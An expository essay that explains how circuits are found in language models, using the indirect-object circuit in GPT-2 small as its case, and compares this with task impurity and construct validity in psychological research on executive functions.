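# Task impurity and construct validity in mechanistic claims about language models

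## How a circuit is found on a templated task

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Much of this research on language models looks for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and some of the connections between them, that researchers believe produces one particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or ending a sentence with the right name. Finding one usually takes hundreds or thousands of prompts that all bring out the behaviour. The easy way to get them is to write one or a few sentences with slots and fill the slots from lists. A task represented by such prompts is called a templated task. Researchers often name the resulting circuit after something much broader than the sentences cover, such as arithmetic or refusal.

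Psychologists have long had the same problem with their own tests, and they use two terms to describe it. Task impurity means that performance on any task also depends on processes other than the one being studied. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures what it is named for. Applying either idea to a circuit requires knowing how researchers get from a sentence with slots to a list of components.

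### The model as a graph

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through this stream, which does no computing itself.

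Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token gives weight to ("attends" to) certain earlier tokens, takes information from their residual streams and adds it to the stream at its own position. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each position separately, transforming what is already in the stream and adding the result. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

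Since a component's input is the sum of earlier outputs, one can draw the whole model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but has been a standard test model in this field. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of these nodes and edges that connects the input to the logits.

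### From a sentence to a score for every edge

The search for a circuit begins with a behaviour and a way to measure it. The best-known case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 such templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in this example. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, so it performs the task reliably on these templates.

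At this point the researcher has fixed what "the task" means for the rest of the procedure. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task in circuit studies is a human concept with no formal specification, and that a dataset stands in for it.

Next, every clean prompt needs a corrupted version that has the same form but should change the model's answer. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The search can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so a different corruption of the same sentence may reveal other components.

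The next step is activation patching. An activation is a component's output on a given prompt. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the logit difference collapses, that component was carrying something the behaviour needs, and if nothing changes, it probably was not. The researcher repeats this for every component. In path patching, a finer version, the replacement reaches only one chosen downstream component instead of all of them, which gives a score to a single edge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines that score as the metric on the normal run minus the metric on the run with the edge patched.

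Patching is one of a family of interventions called ablation, which replace a component's activation with something else to see how the model's behavior changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. Zero is the crudest choice because later components may rely on an earlier component's typical output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and used averages instead.

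Patching can run in either direction, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how the two differ. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component's normal output is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether restoring that output is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a component C produces the answer only when components A and B both work normally. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back, because the other is still corrupted, so the sufficiency test misses both. If either A or B is enough for C, the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test misses them.

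### Faster approximations, and choosing what to keep

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each edge on each prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this work. It works backwards from the output, patching each edge in turn and dropping it if the metric changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. The compute required still grows quickly with the size of the model.

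Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of a patch with gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes. Multiply that rate by the distance between the clean and the corrupted activation, and the product approximates what patching would have done. In the version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of an edge from component *u* to component *v* is

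$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and the corrupted prompt, $L$ is the metric with its sign flipped, and the gradient is with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt $s$. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges at once. Nanda's rough estimate for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling, is a 30,000-fold saving. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found to their surprise that EAP also identified circuits better than ACDC, although it only approximates the quantity that ACDC computes.

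The approximation treats the model as a straight line near one point, and models bend. The metric can be flat right at the clean activation and drop sharply a little further on, in which case the gradient is close to zero and an important edge gets a score close to zero. Hanna and colleagues fixed much of this by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, takes the gradient at each blend and averages:

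$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token vectors of the two whole prompts, and $m$ is the number of blends; five were enough. On a subject–verb agreement task, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG avoided the problem. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

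The usual procedure averages each edge's score over all prompts in the dataset and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Some researchers take the top *n* edges. Others build the circuit greedily, which Hanna and colleagues found gave more faithful results. They aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges. Because the scores are averaged, one dataset yields one circuit, regardless of how much the individual prompts have in common.

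### Faithfulness

The last step is to test the circuit as a whole. The researcher ablates everything outside it, usually with activations from the corrupted prompts, and measures how much of the behaviour is left. The standard score is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the metric (typically the logit difference), $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. Take some invented values. The full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5, and the circuit 3.3. Then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the gap between a model with nothing left intact and the whole model.

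A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit and the model agree on the metric. The score exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, and falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than no circuit. People who read faithfulness as a grade tend to forget that a score above 1 is also a failure to match the model.

This tests whether the whole set of components is sufficient, with the rest of the model held at its ablated values. It does not show whether each component is necessary, or whether a second set in the model would have performed just as well.

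### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked before most of these shortcuts existed. They started at the logits and used path patching to find the heads that affect them directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. For the corrupted prompts they put three unrelated names into the same templates. They ended with 26 attention heads in seven classes:

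| Class of head | What it does on the prompt about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attends back to the first and signals the repetition |
| Induction | Signals the same repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | At the last word, steers the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
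| Name Mover | Attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | Takes over the copying if the Name Movers are ablated |

According to Wang and colleagues, these heads together carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

The evidence for the individual roles is fairly detailed. The Name Movers are three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero). To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a given name and looked at which tokens each head would promote. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the four S-Inhibition heads together, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John"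 and less to "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals, which name was repeated and where it first occurred, and the position signal had the larger effect.

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers by accident. They ablated all three Name Movers at once, expecting the behaviour to vanish, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. This is an example of the either-A-or-B case above in a real model. Anyone who tested only whether the Name Movers were necessary would have concluded that they hardly matter.

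The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the full performance. Wang and colleagues used this plain difference to measure faithfulness; the ratio with the empty circuit came into use later. Because a much smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, they added two more tests. Minimality requires every head to make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is removed. Every head did, though sometimes by only 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. Random removals suggested that they do, but a search for the worst removals found sets of heads for which the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues could not explain most of those sets.

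Two features of the setup limit what the 26 heads can explain. First, the MLP blocks were left intact, and the model cannot do the task when all of those after the first layer are ablated. Second, the averages that replaced the other heads' outputs came from prompts with the same template. This was deliberate, because it removed information about which names appeared and which one was repeated while preserving the sentence's grammar. But a head that helps the model represent that someone is giving something to someone would have much the same output on every prompt from that template. Replacing that output with its average would change little, so the head would not show up as part of the circuit. Nanda similarly notes that patching between two IOI prompts does not reveal how the model determines that it should be looking for a name at all.

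### A shared benchmark

IOI is still used as a test bed. *ObserverBench* (2026) takes the published groups of name-moving heads as given and tests how well one can predict the effect of ablating them in combination. IOI is also one of four tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built to compare circuit-finding methods on equal terms. The others are arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions. Every prompt in the benchmark comes with fixed corrupted partners, because Mueller and colleagues hold that the choice of partner largely defines the task.

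MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size, starting from 0.1% of the edges, and computes two scores from the curve. The first is the area under the curve, which favours circuits that perform well. The second is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better), which favours circuits that behave like the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a random ranking of edges gets 0.75 on the second score and EAP-IG gets 0.03. EAP-IG was the best method on average across the benchmark, and a public competition later that year improved on it somewhat. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that it helped to combine several scoring methods, and also to discard edges whose scores were positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. The second result suggests that the model doesn't use the same edges in the same way on every prompt in a dataset.

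These are real gains in finding circuits that reproduce a behaviour on a given set of prompts. MIB even holds back a private set of IOI prompts with names and objects that do not occur in the public data, so a good score there means that the circuit still works when the slots are filled with new words. But a better search method doesn't help decide what to call the behaviour. In the IOI prompts, "Mary" is the indirect object. It is also the only name that occurs once, and it always appears in the same kind of sentence, in which two people go somewhere and one of them hands something over. A circuit that tracked any one of these facts would get the same answers and could earn the same faithfulness. The three-step algorithm uses only names and repetition, not objects or giving. The original templates alone can't show whether the 26 heads find the indirect object, copy the unrepeated name, or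 handle one sentence pattern. Distinguishing these descriptions requires other prompts, such as the ones with both names repeated that Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried on the same circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

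## Task impurity and construct validity in psychology

Psychologists also get test results that fit several descriptions, as the results for the IOI circuit do. They have argued about this at length in research on executive functions, the general-purpose processes people use to control the rest of their thinking, for instance when they switch between tasks or hold back a habit.

### Why one score mixes several processes

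The Stroop task is a common test of inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response. The word BLUE appears in red ink, and the person has to say "red". People read words more automatically than they name colours, so this takes longer than naming the colour of a row of red asterisks. Psychologists use the extra time as a measure of inhibition. But the person also has to perceive the colour, find its name and pronounce it. Someone who is slow at one of these steps can get a poor score even if their inhibition is normal.

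Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, call this the task impurity problem and cite earlier discussions of it by Burgess (1997) and Phillips (1997). Better test design can reduce the problem but can't remove it, because an executive function acts on other processes, and any test of the function involves those processes too. For example, a test of inhibition has to give people something to inhibit.

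One can write a person's score as

$$X = T + S + E$$

where $T$ is the contribution of the target function, $S$ is the contribution of everything else that the task consistently draws on, and $E$ is random error. If the three are independent, their variances (how much each one differs between people) add up to the variance of the scores. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, divide $T$ further, into a part that belongs to one executive function and a part that all executive functions share. They warn that both parts together can be small compared with $S$ and $E$.

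Task impurity makes a low score hard to interpret. In the spatial *n*-back, a task that Snyder and colleagues discuss, people watch a series of positions on a screen and report whether each matches the one a few steps earlier. A person who does badly might have trouble with updating their memory, with executive control in general, or with locating things in space, or might just have had a bad day.

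A low correlation between two tasks is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose two tasks measure the same function, but that function accounts for only 30% of the variance in each, and the tasks have nothing else in common. They will correlate at .30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that they measure different functions. Now suppose two other tasks measure unrelated functions, but 40% of the variance in each comes from how fast people speak. These will correlate at .40, higher than the two tasks that measure the same function.

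Error lowers correlations further. The reliability of a test is the share of its variance that isn't random error, which psychologists estimate by checking how well the test agrees with itself. If $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of two tests, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free scores would have. Two tests with a reliability of .5 can't be expected to correlate above .5, even if they measure the same thing.

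### What would count as evidence for a name

If a test score always reflects other things besides inhibition, the score alone can't show that the test measures inhibition. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described the kind of evidence that could. At the time, psychologists often validated a test against a criterion, an outside outcome the test was supposed to predict. That is enough for an employer who only wants to know whether a test predicts good work, but it doesn't work for anxiety or intelligence, because no single outcome defines them. Cronbach and Meehl call such an attribute a construct, which researchers postulate and assume affects how people do on the test.

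Their example is an imaginary test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. So the researcher collects other facts. X correlates .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score higher than people without a diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

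The case for the test's construct validity rests on how well all these results fit a theory of anxiety, because none of them alone shows that X measures anxiety. The theory predicts some correlations and the absence of others. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for its laws, which connect constructs to each other and to things one can observe.

Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that if two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as predicted, the result does not show whether the problem is the first test, the second test, or the construct.

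Campbell and Fiske turned part of this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They argued that a good measure should agree with different measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not track constructs it isn't supposed to measure (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Here is an invented example with two executive functions, inhibition and updating (replacing old information in memory with new), each scored once by speed and once by errors. The diagonal shows reliabilities.

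| | Inhibition, speed | Updating, speed | Inhibition, errors | Updating, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition, speed | .80 | | | |
| Updating, speed | .55 | .82 | | |
| Inhibition, errors | .30 | .12 | .75 | |
| Updating, errors | .10 | .35 | .50 | .78 |

Two measures of the same function correlate at .30 for inhibition and .35 for updating. These correlations should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different functions scored in different ways, which are .12 and .10. They meet both criteria. They should also be higher than the correlations between different functions scored in the same way, but those are .55 and .50, so the measures fail. A person's speed score on the inhibition task predicts their speed score on the updating task better than it predicts their score on the other measure of inhibition. A researcher who had calculated only the .30 and the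 .35 would have reported modest convergent validity and missed this problem. With three or more constructs, Campbell and Fiske also expected the constructs to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

A correlation can also be suspiciously high. Cronbach and Meehl note that psychologists expect intelligence test items to get easier with age, but that an item correlating .95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect.

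### Three functions and nine tasks

Before Miyake and colleagues, researchers had repeatedly given people several complex executive tests and found correlations of .40 or less between the tests. Many concluded that there were several independent executive functions. Miyake and colleagues objected that impure and unreliable tests would produce the same low correlations even if there were only one function. They chose three functions well known from the literature, picked three fairly simple tasks for each, and tested 137 students.

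| Function | Task | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Plus–minus | Alternates between adding 3 and subtracting 3 down a list of numbers | Extra time |
| | Number–letter | Judges a number or a letter, depending on where the pair appears | Extra time |
| | Local–global | Says how many lines make up a large figure or the small figures inside it, depending on colour | Extra time |
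| Updating | Keep track | Remembers the last word shown from each of several categories | Accuracy |
| | Tone monitoring | Responds to every fourth tone of each pitch | Accuracy |
| | Letter memory | Recalls the last four letters of a list of unknown length | Accuracy |
| Inhibition | Antisaccade | Avoids looking at a flash in order to catch an arrow on the other side | Accuracy |
| | Stop-signal | Sorts words quickly but holds back when a tone sounds | Failures to stop |
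| | Stroop | Names the ink colour of a colour word | Extra time |

The tasks for each function differ as much as possible on the surface. For example, stopping an eye movement and stopping a spoken word have little in common except that both involve suppressing a response.

The correlations between single tasks were low. They averaged .24 (range .15 to .34) for pairs that were supposed to share a function and .13 (range −.05 to .26) for pairs from different functions. So there was some convergent and discriminant validity, but one could hardly tell from a single correlation whether two tasks shared a function. Keep track, for example, correlated more with plus–minus (.23), a shifting task, than with tone monitoring (.15), which was supposed to measure the same function. Unreliability explains some of the low correlations. Keep track had an estimated reliability of .31 and letter memory .42,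 so by the formula above their correlation could be at most about .36, and the observed value was .34.

Miyake and colleagues then used latent-variable analysis. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a statistical model infers from what several measures share. One can do a rough version by hand. Suppose the three inhibition tasks have nothing in common except inhibition, and call a task's correlation with the latent variable its loading, $\lambda$. Then the correlation between any two tasks is the product of their loadings, and three correlations are enough to work out all three loadings. The Stroop task correlated .20 with the antisaccade task and .18 with the stop-signal task, and those two correlated .19 with each other, so

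$$\lambda_{\text{Stroop}} = \sqrt{\frac{.20 \times .18}{.19}} \approx .44$$

The square of a task's loading is the share of its variance that the latent variable accounts for, which here is about .19. Roughly a fifth of the variance in people's Stroop scores therefore reflects something that the other two tasks also measure. The rest comes from colour processing, speech, noise and whatever else the task involves.

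Miyake and colleagues fitted their main model to all nine tasks at once, and all nine loadings were statistically significant. They also ran an exploratory analysis, which let the software group the tasks freely, and it largely recovered the three intended groups. In that analysis, the shifting tasks loaded .40 to .58 on their factor (another word for a latent variable), and the inhibition tasks loaded .38 to .44 on theirs. Two of the updating tasks, keep track and letter memory, loaded .58 and .57 on the updating factor. The third, tone monitoring, loaded only .22 on updating and .35 on inhibition. Miyake and colleagues later suspected that tone monitoring involves inhibition because people have to resist the urge to keep counting when they reset a counter to zero. They repeated the main analysis without this task and reached the same conclusions.

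The main analysis was a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which tasks belong to which latent variable and then checks how well the model reproduces the data. The statistic χ² measures the misfit, so lower is better:

| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Three correlated functions | 20.29 | 24 |
| Updating and inhibition are the same | 24.29 | 25 |
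| Only one function | 36.17 | 27 |
| Three unrelated functions | 47.03 | 27 |

A more restricted model always fits at least slightly worse, so the test is whether the misfit grows by more than chance would explain. It did for every restricted model, but only narrowly for the one that merged updating and inhibition, where the misfit grew by 4.00 against a threshold of 3.84. In the model that kept all three functions separate, shifting correlated .56 with updating and .42 with inhibition, and updating correlated .63 with inhibition. These correlations are far higher than those between single tasks, because the model removes most of the variation due to error and to processes specific to each task. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the three functions are separate but related, which is the "unity and diversity" of the title.

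Latent variables remove only what the tasks don't share. If three tasks for one function have some other requirement in common, the latent variable captures that requirement along with the target function. In the table of tasks, all the shifting scores are times and all the updating scores are accuracies, so the two functions might look separate only because speed and accuracy are separate, as in the invented matrix. Miyake and colleagues replied that the inhibition tasks mix times and accuracies and still fitted the model well. They could not completely rule out the more general worry that each group of tasks shares some non-executive requirement.

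### What the Wisconsin test turned out to measure

The second half of the study examined tests that clinicians and researchers already used. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, number or shape, and work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After eight correct cards in a row, the rule changes. The main score counts how often people continue with the old rule. Different researchers had described it as a test of shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving or categorization, and according to Miyake and colleagues, nobody had independently tested any of these labels.

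Miyake and colleagues added the Wisconsin test to their model of the three functions. Shifting alone predicted the score with a standardized coefficient of .38, and inhibition alone predicted it with a statistically significant coefficient of .33. A researcher who had measured only inhibition could have reported good evidence that the test measures inhibition. But when both functions were in the model, the coefficient for inhibition dropped to .10. Removing inhibition then barely changed the fit, while removing shifting made it significantly worse. Inhibition had apparently predicted the score because people who are good at inhibition also tend to be good at shifting.

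This supports the label "shifting" over "inhibition", but it's far from showing that the Wisconsin test is a pure test of shifting. A coefficient of .38 means shifting accounted for about 14% of the variance. Miyake and colleagues mention evidence that people can also keep using the old rule because they have trouble rehearsing the current one in verbal short-term memory.

In this study, inhibition predicted performance on the Tower of Hanoi, with a coefficient of .37, although psychologists commonly described the puzzle as a test of planning. People move disks between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Most make whatever move brings the disks visibly closer to the goal instead of planning the whole sequence, so they go wrong when the right move doesn't seem to help. Moves that block the target peg made up a third of the moves in the best solutions but 68% of the places where people first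 went wrong. Miyake and colleagues add that the puzzle might draw more on updating if people did plan ahead and kept subgoals in memory. What a test measures therefore depends partly on how people approach it, which the test's designer doesn't control.

### Inhibition tasks that barely correlate

Three years before the study, Rabbitt had reported that his laboratory could find no consistent ability to inhibit across Stroop-like tasks that shared the same logic but differed in their surface features. Miyake and colleagues hoped that latent variables would reveal abilities that correlations between individual tasks had missed. Much of the later evidence on inhibition has gone against them.

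Friedman and Miyake (2004) wrote that correlations among inhibition tasks are often "not promising". Gärtner and Strobel (2021), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, gave six such tasks to 190 adults and again found low correlations. With standard scores, they could not find a latent-variable model that fitted well. The models improved when they combined speed and accuracy into one score, but only four of the six tasks had significant loadings.

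*Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* (Paap, Anders-Jefferson and colleagues, 2020) examines four tasks in which irrelevant information interferes with the answer. In the flanker task, for example, people report the direction of an arrow while the arrows next to it point the other way. The other three tasks formed a group, but the flanker task didn't correlate with them. Scores also didn't correlate with the 201 students' reports of their own self-control. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, the fault could lie with the tasks, the questionnaires, or the idea that one ability underlies both. Snyder and colleagues give a reason to doubt the questionnaires, which is that whether a student finishes homework on time depends on motivation and a quiet room as well as on executive functions.

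Paap and colleagues also question the name "inhibition" for another reason. A small delay on the harder trials might mean that a person suppresses the irrelevant arrows well, but it might equally mean that they boost the relevant arrow, do both, or exercise no control at all. Researchers can observe the delay, but inhibition is only one proposed mechanism for it.

Latent variables don't always solve the problem of task impurity. Paap and colleagues describe a study by Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer with 11 inhibition tasks, in which one task loaded much more strongly than the others on each latent variable. Each supposedly general factor was therefore mostly the variance of a single task, including its impurities. Rey-Mermet and colleagues concluded that results from one inhibition task should not be generalized beyond it.

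Evidence for the three-function model is mixed. Karr and colleagues reviewed factor analyses of executive tests from 46 samples totalling 9,756 people, and the models researchers had accepted ranged from a single factor to several. When they reanalysed the data from nine adult samples, no model was clearly the best. They suspected that journals had favoured models that fit well in small samples and might not replicate.

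Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026), in *Miyake Revisited*, repeated the study with 247 students, using adapted versions of seven of the original tasks and two replacements. They prefer the three-function model, partly because all of its loadings were significant, but it has little advantage in fit. Its χ² was 34.65, compared with 40.08 for the one-function model. The difference of 5.43 is below the 7.81 needed for significance on the test Miyake and colleagues used. Two other indices, which penalize complexity, are slightly better for the one-function model.

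The three inhibition tasks in this study correlated with each other at between .07 and .13. Unreliability partly explains the Stroop task's weak correlations, because its reliability was only .20. It explains little of the weak correlation between the antisaccade task and the go/no-go task, in which people press a key for one colour and not for another. Their reliabilities of .81 and .67 would allow a correlation of up to .74, but they correlated at .13, which suggests that each task measures something consistently but that the two mostly measure different things.

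Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues, in *A true reflection of executive functioning or a representation of task-specific variance?*, raise the possibility that shifting, updating and inhibition, as psychologists measure them, are not general abilities. Abandoning latent variables would not solve this problem. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* defends their use because no available task reliably isolates a single process, and researchers would otherwise have to rely on single tasks, which are even less pure measures than latent variables.

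### Naming the common factor

Even where the tasks do share something, their correlations don't establish what it is. After the original study, Friedman and Miyake moved to a model with one factor common to all nine tasks and separate factors for the remaining variation in updating and shifting. The model had no separate factor for inhibition, because inhibition correlated almost perfectly with the common factor. Demeyer and colleagues describe two interpretations, both compatible with the correlations. One is that the common factor is inhibition, since most executive tasks require some of it. The other, which Friedman and Miyake favour, is that the common factor is the ability to keep a goal in mind, and that inhibition tasks depend on it especially heavily.

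Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions*, proposed a less flattering name. They wanted to avoid mixing times with accuracies, and also to avoid the usual practice of subtracting an easy condition from a hard one, which tends to produce unreliable scores. So they used the drift–diffusion model, which describes a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The response comes when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. The model uses the times of both correct and wrong answers to estimate several quantities separately:

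- the drift rate, or how quickly a person gathers evidence for an answer
- the distance between the boundaries, or how much evidence the person waits for
- the time taken by everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

Löffler and colleagues estimated drift rates for a set of executive tasks and for three elementary tasks that make minimal executive demands. If executive functions contribute something of their own, the executive tasks should still share variance after controlling for the elementary tasks. They did not, and the general speed of taking in information accounted for all of the one common factor.

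That conclusion depends on the elementary tasks being nearly free of executive control, which they may not be. Friedman and Miyake's common factor is supposed to be an ability that all cognitive tasks need. If so, people also have to keep a goal in mind during the elementary tasks, and controlling for these tasks would remove goal maintenance mislabeled as speed. Still, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who uses the common factor to measure executive function in particular, because performance on very simple tasks seems to capture the factor just as well.

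In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued for a stricter idea of validity. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of validity, but they don't constitute it. In a population where taller people were always heavier, readings from a bathroom scale would correlate with height and with everything that height correlates with, such as shoe size and reach. The scale would still measure weight, because weight moves the dial. For a psychological test, Borsboom and colleagues want an account of the process that leads from question to answer, in which the attribute plays a causal part.

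A factor analysis can show that people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, but it cannot show whether inhibition, goal maintenance or speed of taking in information produces the scores.

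## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison prompts

Researchers who study language models can more easily find out what produces an answer, because they can change one internal step and see what happens. But activation patching always compares two prompts, and the result depends on which two. Before patching, a researcher needs to decide how much the circuit is supposed to explain and which prompts could show that it does.

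### Five levels of claim

The table lists five levels at which the IOI result can be stated. Each level needs its own evidence and the evidence for every level above it.

| Level | The IOI claim at this level | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | On these prompts, 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. | A faithfulness score on these prompts |
| Template family | The heads do this for any names, places and objects in these 15 templates. | New words in the slots, and a score for each template |
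| Task | GPT-2 small uses these heads to complete sentences in which one of two people gives the other something. | Other wordings, lengths and name orders, including sentences in which both names occur twice |
| Capability | GPT-2 small uses these heads to identify indirect objects. | Other tasks that depend on indirect objects, such as answering who received the drink, and signs that the heads matter less to tasks that don't |
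| Behaviour in use | GPT-2 small relies on these heads to keep track of recipients in ordinary text. | Text that nobody wrote for the experiment, in which ablating the heads causes mistakes about recipients |

The evidence from Wang and colleagues mostly supports the second level, but their conclusion describes a circuit "that identifies indirect objects", which is a claim about a capability. It's easy to move from one claim to the other without noticing, because "IOI" names both the dataset and the ability.

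A narrow claim is often enough. A researcher comparing two search algorithms only needs to know how well the circuits they find perform on a shared dataset, but one who wants to switch off a behaviour in a deployed model needs a claim at the fifth level.

### What the task demands

The next step is to list everything the model must do to answer correctly. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" places at least five demands on the model, and one can write a comparison prompt that targets each. The last column shows whether the demand also changes in the comparison that Wang and colleagues used, which puts three unrelated names into the same template.

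| Demand | A change that targets it | Changes with three unrelated names? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | Use "cats" and "dogs" instead of the names | No |
| Detecting repetition | Change the second "John" to "Sally" | Yes |
| Tracking position | Begin with "When John and Mary" | Yes |
| Copying a token | Change "Mary" to "Anna" | Yes |
| Expecting a name after "to" | End with "John wanted to" | No |

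Three demands change at once, so a head that matters to any of them can score high, and the score doesn't show which one. To find out, Wang and colleagues used narrower comparisons. They patched in the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. These heads detect a repetition, but they mostly pass on the repeated name's position.

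One can also check the list against the model's behaviour, without patching. Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the handing over of the drink, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. Adding a sentence about John left the error rate at 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the extra errors. This supports putting repetition on the list. It also suggests that the list is incomplete, because the model was still right about three times out of four when the rule "output the name that occurs once" gave no answer.

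### The contrast as a subtraction

Comparing a clean and a corrupted prompt is a form of subtraction. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write the behaviour that a circuit has to reproduce as

$$Q = M(x_1) - M(x_0)$$

where $x_1$ is the clean prompt, $x_0$ the corrupted one and $M$ the metric. Whatever contributes equally to both terms cancels out. Whatever differs stays in, and the researcher credits it to the construct, including differences that nobody intended. Mueller and colleagues give an example from IOI. If the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

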